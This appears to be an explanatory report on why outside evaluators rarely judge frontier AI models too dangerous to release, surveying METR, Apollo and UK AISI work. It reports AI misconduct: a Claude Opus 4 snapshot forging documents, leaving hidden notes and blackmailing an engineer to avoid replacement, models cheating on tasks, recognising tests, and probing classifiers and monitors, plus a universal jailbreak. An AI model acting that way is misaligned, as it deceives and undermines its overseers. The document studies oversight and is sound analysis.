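# Why safety evaluators seldom issue negative verdicts on frontier models

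## How frontier models are evaluated before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models, called labs, test each one before release. They look for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer networks, and for behaviour that nobody intended, such as deceiving users. An evaluator is anyone who tests a model or reviews a lab's case for its safety. Third-party evaluators, who do not belong to the lab, do some of the testing. When the testing ends, the lab decides whether and how to release the model, unless a government uses its legal powers to intervene.

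### The evaluators

The labs' internal teams get access to a model first and run most of the tests. The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI models can complete on their own and reviews labs' risk assessments. METR lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of which came from partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Apollo Research, in London, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. Commercial firms also sell testing, including Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which specialises in cyberattack tests.

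Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work by arrangement with the labs. Each lab decides whether to give them access. In September 2026, Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

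### The rules a lab writes for itself

A lab's safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards, determines what its internal teams test for. A threshold is a capability or risk level that triggers one of these requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All twelve promise safeguards for deployed models, and nine name conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment.

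When a model reaches a threshold, the lab normally has to add safeguards and can then release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not rule out release.

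Labs can and do revise these policies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, when Astra was nearing the Critical threshold. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It calls the policy voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish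 a framework and comply with it.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic followed the usual sequence with Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The main record is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is about 190 pages long. A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and runs capability tests on several of them. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only Opus 5 fell well short of being able to operate alone, while the finished model refused the tasks. Third-party evaluators can test early or unprotected versions only if the lab provides them. OpenAI has sometimes done so. It reported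 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's survey of labs' safety practices, that it gave outside assessors early snapshots of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

The lab then compares the results with its thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, and treated Opus 5 as having passed it as a precaution. It concluded that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic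 cited further evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether a model could replace its research staff, and it judged that Opus 5 was not close to doing so.

Outsiders can contribute evidence, but the lab still decides whether a model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes METR's findings on AI research as consistent with the company's own assessment.

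Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and applied the matching safeguards. These include classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, controls on who may bypass those classifiers, a bounty programme for people who find vulnerabilities, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible. It also argued that once the safeguards required for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed that threshold, so a system card may cover the question in less detail.

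Safeguards also make release a matter of degree. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic interpreted these as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. UK AISI studied the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, and tested its hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that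 the institute found the model broadly similar to Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, though modestly worse. An outside tester who finds something dangerous at this stage can tell the lab, which then decides how to respond.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. In the risk report, the company argues how much risk the models pose and whether their benefits justify it. In each new system card, it explains what has changed since the last risk report.

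The lab decides whether to release a model. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it had deployed the model "informed by the testing". The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with oversight of Anthropic, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is roughly the risk that the company adds to what other developers already create. An independent third party must review the report if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and it concerns a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI points out that Anthropic can use a risk report to signal that it considers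 the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, and still proceed.

OpenAI also makes the decision itself. For Astra, it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and it promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

### Three different jobs

"Evaluation" covers three jobs: measuring a capability, testing a safeguard and reviewing a lab's written argument.

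Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. These estimates depend heavily on method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that the model achieved through shortcuts in the tasks. Results also depend on how much text the model can process during the test. On one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, a tenfold increase in that amount improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

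Apollo's work fits this description less easily, because it concerns what a model is inclined to do. In one test, Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment, then checked whether the model would fail on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, which makes the good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how third parties should evaluate such tendencies.

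Evaluators test a model's safeguards by attacking them. UK AISI's specialists found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. One successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, whereas testers whose attacks fail have shown only that they did not find a hole with the time and tools they had.

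Someone who reviews a lab's written argument judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may never test the model. The argument may be a risk report or a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI asked for such a review before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had deliberately retrained the model to cause harm, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat the exercise. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and gave reasons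 for declining others.

These jobs can produce a mix of favourable and unfavourable results. A model may have a dangerous capability but adequate safeguards, and a lab may reach the right conclusion by a poor argument. OpenAI's glossary distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. A time horizon of six hours, for example, must be compared with a standard before it can support a verdict on a model.

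In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its safety work from inside the company, giving reviewers a closer view than before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

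OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and critics thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

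### What the labs want outside assessment for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, lists three functions of outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, the outsider checks the lab's own work by repeating its tests, asking whether they measure what they should, or following the reasoning from the evidence to the safety claim. A good reviewer would notice, for instance, if a lab had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. For robustness, outsiders use their own methods to measure the model afresh or attack its safeguards. In supplementation, which is closer to contract work, outsiders provide expertise the lab lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for it. The Forum notes that this function has less to do with judging safety claims.

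The developer runs the overall process. In the Forum's account, internal teams assess the model's capabilities, and the developer applies safeguards and then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. The developer also chooses when and how deeply to involve outside assessors. Outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" the company's own safety processes and governance.

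OpenAI's playbook is mostly about what makes a test result trustworthy. It asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating a capability, testing a safeguard or comparing models. They should also report which system they tested, with what budget, and how they checked for distortions. This is meant to show decision makers which claims the results support.

Neither text gives the outside assessor a veto. The Forum expects attacks on safeguards to inform whether "certain deployments pose significant risks", so the assessor's job includes reporting unfavourable findings, but the developer is responsible for acting on them. Anthropic's framework recommends something closer to a veto for the future. It suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

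Evaluators have published many alarming findings about frontier models, but they have almost never concluded that one was too dangerous to release. The reason may be that the models have been safe enough. It may instead be that evaluators depend on the labs, that the labs control what evaluators publish, that wrongly condemning a safe model would do harm, that the thresholds are vague, or that evaluators have no power to refuse a release.

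## What counts as a negative verdict, and which ones have been published

A negative verdict is a stated conclusion that a model, or the case for its safety, does not meet the standard for release or use. Evaluators publish much criticism that stops short of this. For example, they may report that a model cheated without saying whether a lab should sell it. How rare negative verdicts are depends on how much of this criticism one counts, so it helps to sort the criticism into six grades.

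### Six grades of criticism

The mildest grade is an adverse finding, an unfavourable fact about a model or its safeguards. In June 2026 METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems labs use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Labs also publish adverse findings about themselves. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of its own contractors' work for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody compared any of these findings with a standard for release.

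Someone who declares a threshold reached compares the model with a limit in the lab's safety framework and announces that the model has crossed it, or may have. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, and released the model with the same biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5.1. It announced both decisions in one document.

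A reviewer who judges a safety argument inadequate concludes that the evidence does not support the lab's claim, though the claim may still be true. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts such objections into three levels. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the lab's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the supporting claims but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion, and only a critical issue defeats the argument as a whole.

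An evaluator who judges overall risk unacceptable has weighed the model's abilities, the safeguards and perhaps the benefits, and concluded that the remaining risk is more than anyone should accept. This judgement doesn't determine what the lab should do, since a policy like Anthropic's lets the company judge the industry's overall risk unacceptable and still proceed.

A lab can ignore advice not to deploy a model. Only someone with authority over the release, such as a government, can issue a binding refusal.

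Strictly speaking, an adverse finding or a crossed threshold counts as a negative verdict only if someone concludes from it that the model fails the standard for release. Evaluators and labs publish findings and threshold decisions with almost every major model, but they very rarely draw that conclusion.

### METR's evaluations of models

The fifteen evaluations METR lists run from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR did not advise a lab to hold back a model in any of them. However, the conclusions it was willing to draw changed over that period.

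The early reports are mainly measurements. METR, then named ARC Evals, first tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and judged that they could not yet gather resources and copy themselves without human help. In August 2024 it found that GPT-4o did about as well as people given half an hour per task. A month later it could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview in the time it had. In October 2024 it reported measurements of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not conclude that the model was dangerous.

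In 2025 METR commented more directly on danger. In January it found no significant evidence of dangerous autonomous abilities in o1 or an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in April it reported the same for Claude 3.7. It thought GPT-4.5 unlikely to pose large risks. For o3 and o4-mini it reported longer time horizons and some attempts to cheat, but made no overall judgement of risk. In three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, in February, March and June, it rated them no higher than leading American models already in use.

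The GPT-5 report of August 2025 went further by covering models that did not exist yet. In it, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. Three months later, METR applied this conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It found no changes in design or training relevant to these risks and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

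In June 2026 METR said it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten working days of access, used five tasks, and stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic judged in the system card that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not brought about a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and added that external testing was consistent with this. A reader could easily take that to mean METR had approved the threshold decision, but METR had stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

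The list is also incomplete. METR (2025) names Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 among the models it evaluated in the summer of 2025, but the list has no report on any of them. It also has no report on three Claude Mythos models that METR tested for Anthropic in 2026, although METR published a summary for each.

The first of these summaries reaches a favourable conclusion on little evidence. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the limit. METR did see weaknesses. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several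 weeks. It based this conclusion on the tests, the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more evidence of every kind.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied even more on the developer. It used scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

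### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025 METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk. One would expect these reviews to produce harsher verdicts, since a reviewer can reject an argument without proving that the model is dangerous.

The first review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low. METR mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's tests would reveal it if Opus 4 were reasoning towards harmful goals in a quick, "instinctual" way, though it thought such reasoning unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.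 Some criticism therefore never reaches the public because the lab has already acted on it, which is good for safety but makes the published record look milder than the review was.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

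Two months later METR published its most negative review. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members about their use of the model.

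METR thought this survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions were poorly framed and allowed only coarse answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which matters when a single person is more than 6% of the sample. There was also a gap in the logic, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research completely, but AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which could itself contribute to a catastrophe. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

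METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with that claim if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic because, since the release of Opus 4.6, it had obtained results from its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR also wrote a second version of the review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make, and recommended that people read the original.

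The review contains a negative verdict on the argument and a favourable one on the model. The favourable verdict depended partly on evidence from months of public use, which nobody has on the day of release. If METR had been asked in February, with the survey as its main evidence, it might well have reached a negative verdict on the model too.

Two more reviews followed in the autumn, both of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that report, as The Next Web noted, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work for METR as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk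 Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

METR has never published advice to hold back a model, but Apollo Research has done so through Anthropic. Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025 and published Apollo's conclusions that May in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

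Apollo tested the Opus 4 snapshot for scheming. In these tests, Apollo gives a model a goal, arranges for it to discover that its developers or users want something else, and watches whether it resorts to deception or sabotage. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

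Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early snapshots. It attributed this to the snapshots being too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model before a conversation starts. During training, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. It put the data back and reported that this had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which few real users do, but accepted that the model's reactions were disproportionate and concerning. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

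Whether Anthropic followed the advice depends partly on what counts as following it. It did not release the version Apollo had tested. But Apollo's published result covers only that early snapshot, so the evidence at launch that the final version was better came from Anthropic, and not all of it was reassuring. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 was given information that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. Even when the replacement shared its values, Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

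METR's first review, five months later, gave an outside opinion on the released model. METR asked Anthropic for more detail about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots and about how well its remedies had worked. METR then agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. Apollo had judged a different version, so METR's conclusion does not show that Apollo was wrong.

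The timing probably made the advice easier for Apollo to give and for Anthropic to publish. Apollo was criticising an unfinished model with a fault that more training could reduce, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up the launch. Advice against a finished model just before its release would have been much harder for the company to accept.

### The UK institute

UK AISI has ruled out favourable verdicts. It wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name in February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It saw its job as checking companies' claims, helping them improve their safeguards, advancing the science of testing and keeping the government informed.

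The institute's reasons mostly concern what tests miss. It said it was far from being able to claim that it could draw out everything a determined user might get from a model. Weak performance in one area of hacking did not rule out strong performance in another. The institute would not draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone, but its most thorough human testing took several weeks, and there is little time before a release. It also wanted to match each capability threshold with a set of tests and define in advance which results would count as crossing it, but that work had only begun.

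All this is a better argument against declaring a model safe than against declaring one unsafe. If testers underestimate what a model can do, a clean result means little, but a dangerous ability they have seen is still there. UK AISI did note that testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their methods on the same tasks they use to score it, and it guards against this by keeping the two sets of tasks apart. So the institute could refuse to certify models as safe and still declare some unsafe without contradicting itself. It has not taken on that role, and since no lab needs a certificate from the institute to release a model, nobody can learn anything from the lack of one.

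In December 2026, however, the institute backed a lab's own unfavourable rating when it reported a test result supporting OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The result belongs in the grade for cases where a threshold has been declared reached. Since a Critical rating does not rule out release, the institute could back it without saying whether OpenAI should release either model.

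### Models that labs held back themselves

Labs have sometimes restricted a model without published advice from outside. The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

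Sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI noted that some pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two careful companies can evidently reach different decisions from similar test scores. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so weaker cyber capabilities cannot explain the decision to release it.

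In an older precedent, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the danger of misuse. It published smaller versions in stages and released the full model that November. As with Mythos Preview, the company that imposed the restriction also decided when to move past it, and no outside body had to agree.

A lab may also withhold a model without giving a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk of misalignment from both Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. That alone is not evidence that Anthropic thinks the model is too dangerous to release, since labs build many models for research or as steps towards later products.

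### The record by grade

The table lists each published conclusion under the highest grade it reaches. It leaves out the labs' own decisions to hold models back, because a lab can reverse those at any time.

| Grade | Published cases | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding | Many, including METR on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and METR on misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 had missed | Stayed in use |
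| Threshold declared reached | Several, mostly by labs: Anthropic on Opus 5.5 (CB-1, as a precaution); OpenAI on Astra (Critical for cyber), with later support from UK AISI | Released with added safeguards |
| Safety argument inadequate | One: METR on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Already public; METR agreed that the risk was very low |
| Overall risk unacceptable | None | |
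| Advice not to deploy | One: Apollo on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic released a later version |
| Binding refusal | One, by a government: the US Commerce Department's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Restored on 1 July 2026 |

The count covers METR's fifteen listed evaluations, its three Mythos summaries, its reviews of October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, and the Apollo, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI conclusions described above. It omits the lightweight review of October 2026. It does not cover every system card, and it cannot include advice that evaluators gave labs in private. Apollo's recommendation is the only one in this record, but there may be others outside it.

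Advice against releasing a model could easily be left out of a count of negative verdicts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial had liked the update. The testers' concerns fell just short of a negative verdict because they had not explicitly told OpenAI to stop.

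## What the rarity of negative verdicts can and cannot show

In the published record, one outside evaluator advised a lab not to deploy a model, and none judged a model's overall risk unacceptable. It is tempting to conclude that evaluators go easy on the labs. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Some of the models that evaluators assessed failed a reasonable standard of safety.
2. The evaluators had evidence of the failure.
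3. Without pressure, they would have said so.
4. The pressure comes from the way the work is arranged, and would affect almost anyone who did it.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true.

### The case for and against each premise

The most serious objection is that the models so far may have been safe enough. Many of the dangers METR looks for require a model to work alone for long periods, and until recently models could not. In data METR published with its June 2025 report, the length of task a model could complete half the time was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 9 for GPT-4o, 22 for o1-preview, 54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 92 for o3. A model that fails half of all programming tasks lasting an hour or two is unlikely to be able to automate AI research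 or keep running on the internet without its owners' help. Labs also fix some faults before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, so a released model should be safer than the snapshots testers saw.

The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because there a person does the work and the model only has to give good advice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed assessments may have created a false sense of security. They mainly dispute the idea that making weapons requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that supposedly cannot be learned from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One bomb-maker is limited evidence about growing viruses, but if Brent and McKelvey are right, some of the favourable verdicts of 2025 were wrong.

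The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk has been acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A reasonable standard might well forbid a risk that large, but five years would still pass without a catastrophe about 95% of the time.

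Even if some models were unsafe, the evaluators may have honestly missed the danger. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers may share one connection to it, with capped usage. The tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic wrote of its unreleased Model 2 that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

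Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the lack of time and access seems to be "downstream" of the fact that companies give access voluntarily. If so, dependence on the labs could reduce the number of negative verdicts by limiting what evaluators find out, even if it made no evaluator less candid. That problem calls for a different remedy than evaluators keeping quiet about what they know.

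The best evidence about evaluators' candour comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It had also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful author with no ties to the companies would probably have cut such claims too, so the admission shows that pressure existed but not that it changed the verdict. Evaluators may also hold back because they think a false alarm would do more harm than a missed danger.

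Chan attributes the pressure to testers' reliance on labs for voluntary access, which means they "have to stay on their good side". Money is a less likely source of pressure in METR's case. METR writes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, though labs have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. Evaluators also have a reason to be strict, since one that approved a model shortly before a disaster would lose much of its credibility. And Apollo advised against deploying the Opus 4 snapshot even though it needed the labs' cooperation as much as any other evaluator.

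If the terms on which evaluators work explain why negative verdicts are rare, changing those terms should change what evaluators write. METR's early 2026 exercise is a small test of this, because the companies gave up the right to approve the final public report. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but thought they could not yet make such deployments hard to shut down. This conclusion is blunter than those in most of METR's reports on single models. But METR was also asking a different question and had more information about the companies than usual, so the new terms may not be the reason.

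### Twenty evaluations without a negative verdict

A simple calculation shows how little the lack of negative verdicts reveals. Suppose evaluators assess 20 models and never advise against releasing one. Assume also that they never flag a safe model. The chance that any one evaluation ends in a negative verdict is then the share of models that are unsafe multiplied by the share of unsafe models that evaluators flag.

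Twenty evaluations without a negative verdict are about as likely when most models are safe and evaluators are candid as when many models are unsafe and evaluators rarely report it. If 5% of models are unsafe and evaluators flag 80% of those, each evaluation has a 4% chance of a negative verdict, and the chance of getting none in 20 is 0.96^20, or about 44%. If 30% of models are unsafe but evaluators flag only 10% of those, the chance is 0.97^20, or about 54%.

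| Share of models unsafe | Share of unsafe models flagged | Chance of no negative verdict in 20 | Chance of exactly one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 44% | 37% |
| 30% | 10% | 54% | 34% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.4% | 3% |

The last column is there because the real record contains one case in which Apollo advised against deployment. Counting it hardly changes the comparison between the first two rows.

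The record is strong evidence against the third row. If 30% of models were unsafe and evaluators flagged 80% of those, at least one evaluator would almost certainly have issued a negative verdict by now. More generally, if more than about 14% of evaluations produced negative verdicts, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be below 5%. So if 30% of models are unsafe, evaluators probably flag fewer than half of the unsafe ones.

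More evaluations of the same kind would not show whether negative verdicts are rare because few models are unsafe or because evaluators flag few of the unsafe ones. A hundred evaluations without a negative verdict would suggest that the rate of such verdicts is below about 3%, but either explanation could account for that. The calculation also treats evaluations as independent, which real ones are not. METR carried out many of them, using similar methods on successive models from the same companies. If they all miss the same problems, the lack of negative verdicts is even less informative.

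### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Explaining the rarity of negative verdicts requires separate estimates of how many models are unsafe and how candid evaluators are. The most direct way to get them is for a lab or government to give evaluators a model with a deliberately introduced serious fault, then count how many find the fault and how many report it. Suitable models already exist. Mowshowitz describes an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to seek high scores by cheating. In one coding test, the model cheated significantly less when the exercise was presented as a test for cheating, so an evaluator could plausibly miss the fault. The evaluators would have to believe they were assessing a real product, because otherwise the exercise would measure their skill but not their willingness to give a client bad news.

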